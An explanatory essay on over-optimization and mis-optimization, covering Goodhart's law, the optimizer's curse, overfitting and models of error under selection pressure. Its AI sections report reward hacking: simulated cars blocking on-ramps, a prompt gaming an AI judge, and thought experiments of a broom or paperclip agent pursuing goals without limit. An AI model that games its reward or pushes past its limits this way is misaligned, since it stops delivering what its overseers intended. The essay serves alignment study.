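# Over-optimization and mis-optimization: pushing a target too far and pursuing the wrong one

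## What separates optimizing too hard from optimizing the wrong thing?

Over-optimization and mis-optimization are two ways that pursuing a measurable target can do harm. In over-optimization, the target is useful, but someone pursues it past the point where more of it helps. In mis-optimization, the target never led towards what people wanted, so even modest effort is misdirected. The two are superficially similar because in both, the number goes up while the thing that mattered gets worse. Both occur in economic policy, medicine, management and the training of AI systems, often under other names such as Goodhart's law or reward hacking. "Over-optimization" is an established term, but many writers use it for both failures. "Mis-optimization" is rarer, and writers more often refer to a wrong or misspecified objective.

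An errand shows the difference. An executive is running late for a meeting in a nearby city and tells an assistant to get her there as fast as possible. The assistant finds that a taxi would take about 90 minutes and a train about 100, including the wait, and chooses the taxi. So far the instruction has worked well. But the assistant keeps looking. A helicopter that lands on the hotel roof would take 65 minutes. Speeding to the helipad would save a little more time, and so would taking off from the nearest open ground, with or without the owner's permission. Eventually the assistant arrives at a plan in which a private jet takes off from the street outside and a skydiving instructor jumps with the executive, aiming for the roof. Each new plan is faster than the last, but somewhere around the helicopter the plans start getting worse overall.

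Now suppose the assistant had misheard the name of the city. Even the taxi would take her to the wrong place, and a faster vehicle would only get her there sooner. Someone would have to correct the destination, because searching less hard for a vehicle would not help.

The executive's *goal* is to reach the meeting soon, unhurt, at a reasonable price and without getting anyone arrested. Papers on AI call the goal the true reward, true utility or gold reward. Goals are usually too complex to measure or write down in full. The *target* is the quantity the assistant actually optimizes, here minutes of travel. A *proxy* is a target used in place of a goal that nobody can measure directly.

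*Optimization pressure* is how hard an optimizer pursues the target, measured by how many options it searches, how strictly it selects among them, or how far it moves a system from where it began. Comparing the travel times of a taxi and a train is light pressure, and pricing runways is heavy. In AI training, the pressure can be quantified. *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) sets it with a KL divergence budget, which limits how far a model's distribution of outputs can move from its starting distribution. The *baseline* is the value of the goal before any optimization of the target. For the executive, it is the trip she would have had if the assistant had booked the first thing that came to mind. That trip would probably have been fine, since taxis and trains come to mind because they usually work.

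### A worked example

Suppose that x units of optimization pressure raise the target's score to 10x and make the goal worth 10x − x². The 10x term is the benefit of pursuing the target. The x² term is the harm from a side effect, which hardly matters at low pressure but outweighs the benefit at high pressure. The baseline, at x = 0, is zero.

| Pressure x | Target, 10x | Goal, 10x − x² | Change in goal from the last unit | Goal minus effort, at 2 per unit |
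|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | | 0 |
| 1 | 10 | 9 | +9 | 7 |
| 2 | 20 | 16 | +7 | 12 |
| 4 | 40 | 24 | +3 | 16 |
| 5 | 50 | 25 | +1 | 15 |
| 6 | 60 | 24 | −1 | 12 |
| 8 | 80 | 16 | −5 | 0 |
| 10 | 100 | 0 | −9 | −20 |
| 12 | 120 | −24 | −13 | −48 |

People say an effort like this has gone "past diminishing returns", but they use the phrase for four different conditions. Returns diminish from the start, as the first unit of effort adds 9 to the goal, the second 7 and the third 5. Each unit still adds something, so diminishing returns alone are no reason to stop. But if each unit uses resources worth 2, a sensible person stops at x = 4, because the fourth unit adds 3 and the fifth would add only 1. Going on to 5 would be wasteful, though the goal itself would still be rising.

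Past x = 5 the goal falls. The sixth unit would be a bad idea even if it were free. This is the *turning point*, the amount of pressure at which the goal is highest, and over-optimization begins on the far side of it. The fourth condition is worse again. At x = 10 the goal is back at zero, and beyond this *break-even point* it would have been better never to have started. (Somebody who counts the cost of effort reaches that position sooner, at x = 8.)

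The policy is easy to misjudge when x is between 5 and 10. At x = 8 the goal is at 16, which is well above the baseline but 9 points below its value at x = 5. Anyone who compares the present with the time before the target existed will call the policy a success.

If the target stays at 10x but the goal becomes −2x, every unit of pressure lowers the goal by 2, so the best choice of x is zero. This is mis-optimization, yet the target column of the table would be unchanged. Measuring the goal locally may not distinguish the two cases either. At x = 6, the earlier goal, 10x − x², is falling at a rate of 2 per unit, the same rate at which −2x falls everywhere. A manager who took over at that point and made a small change to x could not tell which situation she had inherited. The difference shows near x = 0, where 10x − x² rises with pressure and −2x falls.

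### Two questions to ask of a target

Does optimizing the target a little improve the goal, at least at first? And is the option that scores highest on the target also the best one for the goal?

An inaccurate target can be harmless if it points the right way at first and its optimum is also good. Wahi (2026), in *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task*, gives the simple example of a proxy that equals the true reward plus a constant. Every value is wrong, but the proxy still ranks all the options correctly, just as a kitchen scale that reads 20 grams heavy still shows which potato is heaviest. If a target points the right way at first but has its optimum in the wrong place, optimizing it hard enough will produce over-optimization. Mis-optimization occurs when the target points the wrong way from the start and its optimum is also bad.

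The remaining combination, a decline followed by an improvement, fits neither term well. Wahi cites a 2025 analysis by Khalaf and colleagues that identifies this pattern as possible. In such a case, a little optimization does harm, though more may do good.

Judging by how people choose proxies, most seem to pass the first test and fail the second, though nobody has counted. *Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) supports the first half of this claim, arguing that designers picture an ordinary range of behaviour and pick a measure that tracks the goal within it. The paper therefore defines a proxy as a reward that correlates positively with the true reward over the situations that a *base policy* encounters, a policy being a system's rule for choosing actions. In its traffic simulator, where a few autonomous cars influence a larger flow of human drivers, the goal is short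 commutes and the proxy is average speed. The two go together under ordinary driving. But a policy optimized for average speed had the autonomous cars block the on-ramps, so highway traffic moved freely while the cars on the ramps waited indefinitely. The true reward was about 25 times worse than under the base policy.

The same thing happened in Laidlaw and colleagues' four other environments: a pandemic simulation, a model of insulin dosing, a toy world in which a robot waters tomatoes, and the training of a language model on a learned score. In each, the proxy correlated with the true reward at the start, but unrestrained optimization drove the true reward below the baseline. When they penalized policies for straying from the base policy, using the best-performing form of penalty, optimizing the same five proxies raised the true reward above the baseline. This is good evidence that the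 proxies were reasonable targets and that the harm came from optimizing them too hard.

In *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022) asked when a proxy is safe no matter how hard it is optimized. They call a proxy "unhackable" if raising its expected value can never lower the expected true reward. They proved that, across all policies, including those that choose at random, two reward functions can meet this condition only if one of them is constant, which makes it useless as a guide. The condition is stricter than requiring the two rewards to share an optimum, because it forbids a loss at any step along the way. The theorem therefore doesn't show that any particular proxy leads to a bad outcome, but it does mean that a designer can hardly ever rule out trouble from the proxy's form alone.

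The essay *Constructing Goodhart* uses trade-offs to explain why a target can help at first and harm later. Its example is the old story of a Soviet nail factory that planners judged by the number of nails it made. Once the factory has made every improvement that requires no trade-off, it can make more nails only by making them smaller or weaker. If its managers were perfectionists who made too few nails, pushing for numbers helps for a while, but continued pushing leads the factory to make huge quantities of tiny, useless nails. According to the essay, random measurement error alone would not cause this reversal. If a proxy is the goal plus unrelated noise of roughly constant size, pushing it as hard as possible is still the best policy on average.

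*Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) gives a small numerical example that involves both optimizing too hard and optimizing the wrong thing. A text generator produces output A 49% of the time, B 49% and C 2%. Their true acceptability is 0.9, 0.6 and 0.4, respectively. A flawed reward assigns them 0.62, 0.48 and 0.64, because it partly rewards a spurious feature that C has in abundance. Over the generator's ordinary output, the reward correlates strongly with acceptability (about 0.88), but its highest score goes to C, the least acceptable output.

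How much this matters depends on the optimization pressure. Suppose the system uses best-of-n: it draws n outputs and keeps the one with the highest score, using the same reward however large n is. With a single draw, the average acceptability is 0.743. Extra draws help at first because they replace B with A, and the average rises to 0.844 at four draws. After that, more draws mainly give the rare C more chances to appear, and C is kept whenever it does. At 19 draws the average is below its single-draw value, and with unlimited draws it falls to 0.4.

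### Goodhart's law and the varying use of the words

The best-known statement about targets that go bad comes from the Bank of England economist Charles Goodhart. In a 1975 article on British monetary policy, he wrote that "any observed statistical regularity will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon ...". Most people know it as "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, trace the rewording to Keith Hoskin and its popularity to the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern, both writing in the 1990s.

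Goodhart's own point was narrower than the slogan. *What is Goodhart's Law?* (Steele, 1999) explains it with wedding rings. Ring sales in April predict weddings in June and births a year or so later. If a government tried to slow population growth by restricting ring sales, couples would marry without rings or have children without marrying, and the correlation would disappear.

This is mis-optimization as defined above, because even a mild restriction on rings does nothing about births. The correlation test can miss this problem, since ring sales would pass it easily. The first question about a target is what happens to the goal when somebody tries to change the target, and data collected when nobody was trying can only suggest an answer.

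Under both wordings of the law, a measure stops being informative, but the goal need not get worse. Majka and El-Mhamdi describe a "benign" case in which the correlation between target and goal fades to nothing under pressure while the goal keeps rising, so the law holds without any harm. *Embedded Agency* (2019) ties the law more closely to harm by calling it the "misspecification-amplifying effect", in which the target is slightly wrong and pressure makes the error matter. Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, concede that writers have stretched the term so far that its meaning is perhaps ambiguous.

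Writers use "over-optimization" in different senses. Some mean simply too much optimization for a given purpose. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) describes it as happening when optimization pressure "increases too much", which leaves open how much is too much. Manheim and Garrabrant give a more precise definition, in which a metric that can improve a system is used so much that further optimization is "ineffective or harmful". Lambert's textbook, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, uses a narrow definition in which the true objective must "get better, then get worse". Lambert distinguishes this from overfitting, where a model keeps improving on data too narrow to represent its eventual use.

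Aouad and colleagues' definition covers any regime in which more proxy reward strictly lowers true reward, which includes both failures. Wahi checks whether the score rises while the quality of the work falls from one optimization step to the next, but treats this only as a signal, because an exploit can be present from the start or leave quality unchanged. Wahi reports an example of the latter from a production system, where a revised prompt raised the pass rate that an AI judge awarded for reasoning from 23.1% to 80.0%, mostly by adopting the judge's favoured vocabulary, while the system's precision at identifying defects stayed the same.

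Others use *reward hacking* loosely for scoring well on a proxy in ways that do not serve the goal, but Laidlaw and colleagues apply the term only when the true reward falls below the baseline. They also exclude targets that opposed the goal from the start, such as the true reward with its sign reversed, because these were never reasonable proxies.

Applied to the worked example, these definitions place the start of the trouble at quite different points.

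| Whose definition | Trouble begins if the goal is 10x − x² | Trouble begins if the goal is −2x |
|---|---|---|
| Manheim and Garrabrant | at x = 5, where more pressure stops helping | does not apply, as the metric never helped |
| Lambert | past x = 5 | does not apply, as the goal never rose |
| Aouad and colleagues | past x = 5 | at once |
| Wahi (as a signal) | past x = 5 | at once |
| Laidlaw and colleagues (reward hacking) | past x = 10 | does not apply, as 10x is no proxy for this goal |

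El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, distinguish a weak form of Goodhart's law, in which over-optimizing is useless for the goal, from a strong form, in which it is harmful. Majka and El-Mhamdi make this precise using the value the goal approaches as the target goes to its extreme, and they reserve "strong" for cases in which the goal approaches its lowest possible value. Both 10x − x² and −2x do that if x can grow without limit. Classifying by end state therefore groups the over-optimized target with the hopeless one, even though the first yields 25 points at x = 5.

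## Can the right target be optimized too hard?

If the target is the goal itself, an option that scores higher on the target is better by definition. A harder search can then only find something as good or better, so there can be no turning point. Wherever a turning point exists, the target must therefore differ from the goal somewhere. In the worked example, the harm came from the missing x² term, and an optimizer maximizing 10x − x² would have settled on x = 5 no matter how hard it searched. On this argument, over-optimization is mis-optimization whose harm appears only once the target is pushed far enough.

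The logic is sound, but it is useful only if somebody could have supplied the missing term. In several situations, people seem to have the right target and still overdo it. The question in each is whether a fuller statement of the goal would have prevented the harm.

### The cost of searching

The argument covers only how outcomes rank, not the work of finding them. An assistant who spends an hour pricing helicopters delays the executive by an hour, no matter how fast the helicopter is.

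The economist Herbert Simon built a theory of decisions around this problem in the 1950s. He proposed that people *satisfice*, meaning they set an aspiration level, look at options one at a time, and take the first that reaches it. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bounded Rationality*, Simon originally considered this a poor approximation of full rationality, for people who "have not the wits to maximize".

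Satisficing can also be the best possible policy, as it is in one of Simon's own examples, selling a house. Suppose offers arrive one at a time, each equally likely to be anywhere between £200,000 and £300,000, and waiting for each one costs the seller £2,000. If she holds an offer of £280,000, the next has a 20% chance of beating it, by £10,000 on average, so waiting for it is worth £2,000, exactly what it costs. She should therefore take the first offer of £280,000 or more, and on average she will clear £280,000 after costs. A seller who cares only about the price and holds out for £299,000 will usually sell for more. But she will wait for about 100 offers, at a cost of £200,000, and would have done far better to accept the first one.

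The same reasoning applies to thinking. *Rational Metareasoning for Large Language Models* (2024) takes up a rule that Stuart Russell and Eric Wefald published in 1991, that an agent should stop thinking and act when no further computation has a positive value. The *value of computation* is the expected improvement in the decision from more thinking, minus a penalty for the time or energy it uses.

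So far the reduction succeeds, because the right target is the highest price minus the cost of waiting rather than the highest price alone. Many economists think satisficing in general can be reduced this way, and that limited agents are maximizers once you spell out their constraints. *We Are Optimizers* similarly argues that the case for genuine satisficing looks weak when all the options are already available and more plausible when the agent has to find them. Artinger, Gigerenzer and Jacobs (2022), in *Satisficing*, point out that the optimal search strategy is often a satisficing rule. In the "secretary problem", an employer sees candidates in random order and can hire only the one in the room. To have the best chance of hiring the best candidate, the employer should reject the first 37% and then hire the first who is better than all of them.

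Simon replied that sellers don't have the information the calculation needs, because the £280,000 threshold depends on knowing the range of offers in advance. He thought a seller without that knowledge would start with a high price, watch the offers and adjust. Artinger and colleagues report that nearly all the dealers in a study of the online used-car market did this, setting a high price and cutting it at fixed intervals until the car sold.

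A more basic difficulty is that deciding whether to keep thinking also takes time and effort. Thorstad (2022), in *Two paradoxes of bounded rationality*, illustrates the resulting regress with retirement savings. The first problem is how much to save. A fuller version includes the choice of how to deliberate about saving, and a still fuller one includes the choice of how to choose a way of deliberating. Each version improves on the last in the same way, so there is no obvious place to stop, and the later versions look less and less like problems a real person faces. The statistician Leonard Savage worried about this in 1967, using the example of a bet on a remote digit of π, where computing the digit could cost more than the prize. He suspected that a theory that allowed for the cost of thinking would run into paradox, but he could not prove it.

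Thorstad's own solution is to judge the decision and the deliberation separately. Suppose somebody looking for a conference hotel rejects an excellent $100 room because it is six miles away and her limit is five, then books a mediocre one for nearly $150. She may have picked the wrong room even though she searched sensibly. This weakens the reduction a little. The house seller can easily write down the full goal, but in general somebody has to stop adding terms before the goal is complete, and they can't work out when to stop from the goal itself.

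### Estimates and the optimizer's curse

Even someone who knows exactly what they want usually has to choose from estimates. Smith and Winkler (2006), in *The optimizer's curse*, showed that the option with the highest estimate will on average turn out worse than its estimate, even if every estimate is unbiased. This happens because choosing the highest estimate favours options that were overestimated as well as options that are good.

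The effect grows with the number of options. If all the options are equally good and the estimates have independent, normally distributed errors with a standard deviation of 1, the apparent best of three options looks 0.85 better than it is, on average. With 10 options the average overestimate is 1.54, and with 100 it is about 2.5.

A wider search brings more disappointment, but that alone is not over-optimization, because disappointment is not harm. If all the options are equally good, the choice makes no difference and only the forecast is wrong. If they differ, choosing the highest estimate helps. Smith and Winkler's correction (2007) to their own simulation reports results for three options as the gap between their true values widens. At a gap of 1, the expected disappointment is still 0.54 (originally published as 0.22), yet the chooser finds the best option 73% of the time, compared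 with 33% for a random pick.

A reader's comment on the essay *Goodhart's Curse and Limitations on AI Alignment* imagines an AI system that can compare any two plans and report which is better, but never estimates how good either one is. Its results can't fall short of its estimates, because it makes none. Yet if it ranks plans in the same order as a system that does make estimates, it will make the same choices and get the same results. The essay's author replied that something like the curse probably still applies to such a system, but conceded that nobody seemed to have proved it.

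The comment is right as long as the errors are all about the same size. When they are not, a wider search can lower the true value of what it finds. Suppose a funder is comparing programmes whose true effects vary around zero with a standard deviation of 100 lives. For 15 well-studied programmes, the errors in the estimates have a standard deviation of 50, and choosing the highest estimate saves about 155 lives on average. The funder then adds 15 speculative programmes, which are just as good on average but have errors with a standard deviation of 200. A speculative programme now has the highest estimate more than nine times out of ten, mainly because its error is large. The average number of lives saved falls to about 90, which is still better than choosing a programme at random.

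*The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It* summarizes a Bayesian remedy proposed by Smith and Winkler. The chooser starts with a prior belief about how good such options tend to be, then moves each estimate part of the way towards it, going further when the estimate is less reliable. In the funder's case, the formula multiplies the estimates for well-studied programmes by 0.8 and those for speculative ones by 0.2. A speculative programme's estimate of 400 lives drops to 80, while a well-studied programme's estimate of 250 drops only to 200. If the funder ranks programmes by these adjusted estimates, adding more programmes to the list can't lower the expected result.

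The funder needed a fuller statement of the uncertainty, not of the goal, because it already knew that it wanted to save lives. Such a statement is hard to produce outside a made-up example, because nobody observes the true effects and the errors separately. *Goodhart's Curse and Limitations on AI Alignment* argues that, without perfect information, correcting the estimates only moves the distortion into the correction. That seems too pessimistic, since even a rough adjustment would have helped this funder avoid most of the bad choices, but some of the problem does remain.

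### Overfitting

*Overfitting* is an example from machine learning. Suppose a designer wants a program that can recognize animals in new photographs, and trains it on a fixed collection of old ones. At first the program improves on both sets. Later it starts to fit coincidences in the collection, such as the snow behind most of the huskies, and its error on new photographs rises while its error on the training photographs keeps falling.

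The machine-learning researcher Jascha Sohl-Dickstein calls this a "strong version" of Goodhart's law, in which optimizing a measure effectively enough will make the thing it was meant to measure worse. He adds that the optimizer's curse can't be the whole explanation, because it accounts for a growing gap between the score and the true value but not for a fall in the true value itself.

Sohl-Dickstein illustrates the fall by fitting three models to ten points on a graph. The model with 4 adjustable parameters can't fit every point, so it produces a smooth curve that passes near them. The model with 10 parameters has just enough to fit all ten, but its curve swings wildly between them, so its predictions for new points are terrible. The model with 10,000 parameters also fits every point, but with a smooth curve. With so many parameters, many different curves fit the data, and the usual training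 methods tend to find one of the smoother ones.

As models grow, their error on new data falls, rises and then falls again, a pattern researchers call *double descent*. In some large networks, error follows the same pattern during training, so it starts to fall again if training continues long enough. This complicates the idea of optimizing too hard, because a rise in error may not mean that the best point has passed.

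In double descent, error falls a second time on new examples that resemble the training data, which is no reason to expect that optimizing harder will eventually fix a bad target. A program trained on wrong labels would learn to repeat those errors more reliably, and Sohl-Dickstein thinks it would be a terrible idea to try to fix institutions by making them ever better at pursuing misaligned goals.

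Reducing over-optimization to pursuit of the wrong target looks strained in this case. "Accuracy on photographs nobody has taken yet" fully states what the designer wants, but she can't train the program on photographs that don't exist. If optimizing the score on the old photographs counts as pursuing the wrong target, then so does all learning from a finite sample. The designer's usual remedy is *early stopping*, which keeps the same target but pursues it less far. She sets some photographs aside, checks the program against them during training, and stops when it begins to do worse on them.

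### A bounded task without a bound on effort

Even a limited task may be optimized too hard, though there seems to be nothing left to optimize once it is done. Soares (2017), in *Ensuring Smarter-than-human Intelligence Has a Positive Outcome*, illustrates this with a scene from the film *Fantasia*. Mickey Mouse enchants a broom to fill a cauldron with water, and the broom carries on until the room floods. Soares imagines the broom as a program that scores 1 if the cauldron is full and 0 if it is empty. The target looks modest because extra water earns no extra points.

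But the broom maximizes its *expected* score, which here is the probability that the cauldron is full. If that probability is 99.9%, one more bucket might raise it to 99.95%, since there could be a slow leak, or "full" could mean slightly above the brim. The gain is only 0.0005 of a point, but the score has no penalty for adding water, so the broom will keep fetching it as long as doing so makes a full cauldron even slightly more likely.

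The philosopher Nick Bostrom gives a similar example of an agent told to make exactly one million paperclips. It has no reason to make more, because that would lower its score. But it can never be completely sure that it counted correctly, so it may put unlimited resources into recounting.

In principle, a fuller statement of the goal would stop the broom. If a full cauldron is worth 1 and each unnecessary bucket on the floor subtracts 0.01, the twentieth of a percentage point isn't worth another bucket. Soares agrees that missing terms are part of the trouble. But the score would have to account for every side effect, including those that nobody thought of, because an optimizer will often push whatever its score omits to an extreme. Mickey wanted something simpler, a broom that would, in Soares's phrase, "not try too hard", even with plenty of time and water to spare. A better description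 of a full cauldron wouldn't give him that, because his request is about the amount of effort. Soares calls the attempt to make this request precise *mild optimization*, and treats it as an open research problem.

### Spare capacity

Keeping people and machines busy nearly all the time can cause long queues, though managers often try to do it because idle time looks like waste. In the simplest model in queueing theory, one server deals with customers who arrive at random and take varying amounts of time to serve. If the server is busy for a fraction u of the time, the average number of customers waiting or being served is u/(1 − u), or 4 at 80% utilization, 9 at 90% and 19 at 95%.

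Suppose a clinic with one doctor earns 100 an hour while the doctor is busy, and each patient in the building costs it 1 an hour in complaints, space and lost goodwill.

| Utilization | Average number of patients present | Earnings minus cost of patients present, per hour |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1 | 49 |
| 80% | 4 | 76 |
| 90% | 9 | 81 |
| 95% | 19 | 76 |
| 99% | 99 | 0 |

The clinic does best at 90%, and at 99% it does no better than if it had never opened. Going from 80% to 95% would raise earnings by nearly a fifth but leave the clinic no better off overall.

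These are long-run averages for steady demand, and the risk is greater when demand changes. If 10% more patients turn up, a clinic running at 80% has enough idle time to absorb them. It moves to 88% and has about seven patients in the building. A clinic running at 95% would need 104.5% of its doctor's time, so its queue will grow for as long as the extra demand lasts.

This example best supports the reduction argument. Utilization was never the goal, and anyone who makes the last column of the table the target can maximize it as hard as they like. The only excuse for not doing so is that the burden of waiting falls on patients and may not appear in the clinic's accounts.

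### Does the difference matter?

In all of these cases, the quantity being optimized differed from what people wanted. Over-optimization therefore always involves a wrong target, if "target" includes estimates and samples as well as stated aims. Over-optimization and mis-optimization then differ in degree, according to how far pursuing the target leads toward the goal before it leads away. The difference also depends on the starting point, since pushing for more nails would help a factory run by perfectionists but only harm one that already makes flimsy nails.

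But people draw the distinction to decide what to do, and the remedies differ. A better target cures both failures, while less pressure cures only over-optimization. If better targets were always easy to find, nobody would need to know which failure they had. The clinic needs only a new formula. Nobody can fix the target so easily for the animal-recognition program, or for the broom without listing everything Mickey cares about, so it matters a great deal that holding back works in those cases. Calling all of these "the wrong target" is accurate, but it hides that the house seller should add a term to her goal, the funder should discount weak evidence, and the designer should stop training.

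The same question arises in a dispute about AI systems. Soares separates two ways in which an AI trained to make people happy might go wrong. It might acquire a single, clean concept of happiness that matches the human one in ordinary cases but differs from it in extreme ones, so that a powerful system ends up keeping people in cells on opioids. Or it might never have pursued happiness, only a jumble of other goals that happened to balance out as helpful behaviour in training and stop doing so when its abilities or surroundings change. Humans are an example of the second. In Soares's talk, natural selection "optimized" brains only for passing on genes, but people ended up caring about love, beauty and good food, which went along with reproduction until they invented birth control.

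Soares thinks the remedies differ. Designers would have to make the clean concept match the human one even in strange cases. With the jumble, they would first have to get the system to care about one thing in particular. Making the system clever enough to understand what people mean by "happiness" would not be enough in either case, because it could understand the word and still pursue something else.

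One reply is that the difference is only a matter of degree, because both systems have a wrong goal that matched the right one during training and diverged from it later. It is also unclear what makes a goal "one clean concept", since the number of concepts depends on the vocabulary used to describe it. Designers can't realistically ensure that a system has a single goal unless they already know how to give it a particular one, and if they knew that, they could give it the right one.

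The reply is persuasive that there is no sharp boundary, but less persuasive about the remedies. If the system has a nearly right concept that fails only at the extremes, keeping it away from them should preserve most of the benefit. But if its good behaviour depends on a balance among unrelated goals, a change of circumstances could upset that balance even under mild optimization pressure, and limiting optimization would protect much less.

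## Why does a measure that worked stop working under pressure?

Whether optimizing less helps depends on why the target and the goal diverge. Manheim and Garrabrant distinguish four mechanisms that often occur together: regressional, extremal, causal and adversarial.

### Four mechanisms

The *regressional* mechanism comes from noise. Suppose a company scores job applicants with a test, and each score is the sum of ability and luck. Ability and luck vary equally and follow normal distributions. On average, luck accounts for half of the amount by which a high score exceeds the mean. An applicant who scores 4 points above the mean is probably 2 points better than average, and one who scores 6 points above is probably 3 points better. This is the optimizer's curse again. Expected ability still rises with the score, so the company should hire the top scorer. Manheim and Garrabrant consider this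 mechanism the most fundamental of the four because every inexact measure has it.

In the *extremal* mechanism, the measure tracks the goal over the ordinary range and fails outside it. This can happen because the model is too simple. In the earlier worked example, the goal was 10x − x². Someone who had only seen values of x up to 0.5 would find that 10x predicted the goal to within about 5%, but at x = 10 the missing x² term cancels the entire benefit. It can also happen because the relationship itself changes. Wind speed depends on height in one way near the ground and in another above the atmospheric boundary layer, the lowest part of the atmosphere. The designer of a kite-borne turbine can't learn from tower readings, however accurate, how wind behaves above that layer.

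The *causal* mechanism begins when somebody acts on the system instead of choosing among the options it already offers. The government that restricted wedding rings made this mistake. Manheim and Garrabrant give a milder case involving two school tests. Suppose a student's score on each test is the sum of a general skill at taking tests and knowledge of that subject, and that the skill and the two kinds of knowledge vary independently and by the same amount. The two scores then have a correlation of 0.5. If a teacher coaches test technique until every student is equally skilled at it, the correlation drops to zero. The students may be better off for the coaching, but a good score on one test no longer helps predict the score on the other. A regulator's understanding can even be correct until she acts on it, as when a planner builds so many windmills in a windy valley that they slow the wind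 that attracted her.

In the *adversarial* mechanism, other people exploit the measure for their own aims. Suppose a city awards a contract to the bid with the highest score, which reflects both quality and presentation. Half the bids are polished and half are plain. Half of all bids come from friends of the broker who draws up the shortlist. Neither polish nor friendship is related to quality. The broker keeps the polished bids from friends and the plain bids from strangers. The shortlist looks fair because half of it still comes from strangers, but polished bids score higher, so the friends tend to win. If the city had picked from the shortlist at random, the broker would have gained nothing. The winning bid need not be bad, but the city has lost control over who gets the contract.

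Incentives can cause a similar problem. British officials in colonial India supposedly paid a bounty for dead cobras, and people bred cobras to collect it. If breeding a cobra costs less than catching one, a bounty too small to make hunting worthwhile could still make breeding profitable.

### How much pressure does each one need?

Filling a cup with water shows the difference between an extremal failure and a causal one. Someone who wants the water as close to the brim as possible may keep pouring until it spills. This is an extremal failure, and stopping earlier would have prevented it. Someone else may push the cup against a wall to catch more water, and break it. This is a causal failure, because one small push is enough to break the cup and pouring less would not have prevented that.

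Extremal failures are the clearest cases of over-optimization, because they do no harm until the pressure is high enough to reach the region where the measure fails. Causal failures are often mis-optimization, as the restriction on rings was, but some build up gradually. A thousand windmills may noticeably change the wind even if ten do not. With adversaries, the harm depends on how hard the regulator pushes, how much effort the adversaries make, and what they stand to gain. Regressional error by itself is neither over-optimization nor mis-optimization, as the example of the job applicants shows.

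The job applicants also differ from the cup because the company can reject a candidate without consequence, whereas breaking a cup is irreversible. Abram Demski's essay *Selection vs Control* distinguishes *selection*, which compares many candidates and keeps the one with the best score, from *control*, which steers a single system. The essay *Control vs Selection* illustrates the distinction with two ways of finding a target. A heat-seeking missile keeps turning towards more heat, which is control. A device that could teleport someone to any point in space and back would allow selection. Demski points out that requiring an "optimizer" to search through possibilities internally rightly excludes bottle caps, which merely hold water in, but also excludes controllers, some of which are far more powerful.

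Causal failures are especially dangerous in control, because the harm from an action may become apparent only after the controller has taken it. Demski has also doubted whether Goodhart's law applies to controllers. A selection process has an explicit score, which an observer can compare with what its designers wanted. A controller's objective usually has to be inferred from its behaviour. If somebody builds a controller with one objective in mind and gives it another, the problem looks like plain misspecification. Demski held this view tentatively and soon softened it to the claim that applying the law to controllers is more complicated.

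The doubt seems right for the simplest cases. A thermostat wired to a sensor in the wrong room is an example of mis-optimization, because its target is wrong from the moment someone switches it on. Calling this Goodhart's law adds nothing, since there was never a useful relationship between the sensor's reading and the temperature of the right room that could collapse under pressure.

### A measure that is the goal plus error

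El-Mhamdi and Hoang analyse a measure M that equals the goal G plus an error. In most of their results, the error is independent of the goal, so knowing how good an option is doesn't help predict the error in its score. They model selection as ranking a large pool of options by M and keeping only the top fraction, where a smaller fraction means more pressure. They ask how good the remaining options are on average.

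The answer depends on the *tail* of the error, meaning how quickly errors become rarer as they get larger. Normal errors have a thin tail, so an error of five standard deviations almost never occurs. With exponential errors, each additional unit of size makes an error rarer by the same factor. Power-law errors have a thicker tail. Doubling the size of an error makes it rarer only by a fixed factor, such as eight, so enormous errors occasionally occur.

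The table shows this model's results for three measures, each of which has a correlation of 0.96 with the goal over the full pool. In the normal case, the table gives the goal in standard deviations above its average. In the other two, the goal is equally likely to take any value between 0 and 1.

| Share of options kept | Average goal: normal goal, normal error | Average goal: bounded goal, exponential error | Average goal: bounded goal, power-law error |
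|---|---|---|---|
| All | 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 50% | 0.76 | 0.74 | 0.75 |
| 10% | 1.68 | 0.91 | 0.92 |
| 1% | 2.55 | 0.91 | 0.85 |
| 0.1% | 3.23 | 0.91 | 0.72 |
| 0.01% | 3.79 | 0.91 | 0.61 |
| One in a million | 4.74 | 0.91 | 0.52 |

With normally distributed error, the goal keeps rising as selection gets stricter, though each tenfold increase in selectivity adds less than the one before. The correlation between measure and goal among the selected options falls towards zero extremely slowly. If the error varies a tenth as much as the goal, El-Mhamdi and Hoang's approximation suggests that the measure stays informative until someone picks only about one option in 5 × 10²¹.

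With exponential error, the goal levels off once only about the top 9% remain. Selecting further neither helps nor hurts, which is the weak form of Goodhart's law. With power-law error, the goal peaks when about the top 8% remain, then falls back towards its starting value as selection continues. This is the strong form.

The reason is how far the survivors overshoot the cut. Suppose the cut is at 2. An option with a goal value of 1 needs an error of at least 1 to pass, and an option with a goal value of 0 needs an error of at least 2. With exponential error, survivors overshoot by the same amount on average, however large an error they needed, so their scores can't be used to tell which is better. With the power-law error in the table, errors of at least 1 average 1.5 and errors of at least 2 average 3, so the better option scores 2.5 on average and the worse one scores 3. Raising the cut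 further then tends to remove the better options first. In El-Mhamdi and Hoang's model, the correlation among the survivors can fall to about −0.5.

Thick tails can also make a measure more reliable under pressure. This happens when the goal and the error both follow power laws and the goal's tail is sufficiently thicker, because an extreme score then most likely belongs to an extremely good option. With log-normal error, El-Mhamdi and Hoang's computations show the goal rising, falling and then rising again to a new high as pressure increases. They have not proved this and warn that the numerical results may be unreliable.

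El-Mhamdi and Hoang call the power-law case strong because the measure becomes negatively correlated with the goal. Majka and El-Mhamdi use a stricter definition, under which the same case is weak because the goal returns to its average rather than its minimum.

### How selective is it safe to be?

El-Mhamdi and Hoang offer a rule of thumb for selecting the top scorers on a measure whose errors may follow a power law. The fraction kept should be at least the standard deviation of the error divided by that of the goal. This ratio equals √(1/ρ² − 1), where ρ is the correlation between the measure and the goal. With a correlation of 0.9, the smallest fraction that can be kept is about half, and with 0.99 it is about 14%. Selecting the top 1% safely would require a correlation of 0.99995.

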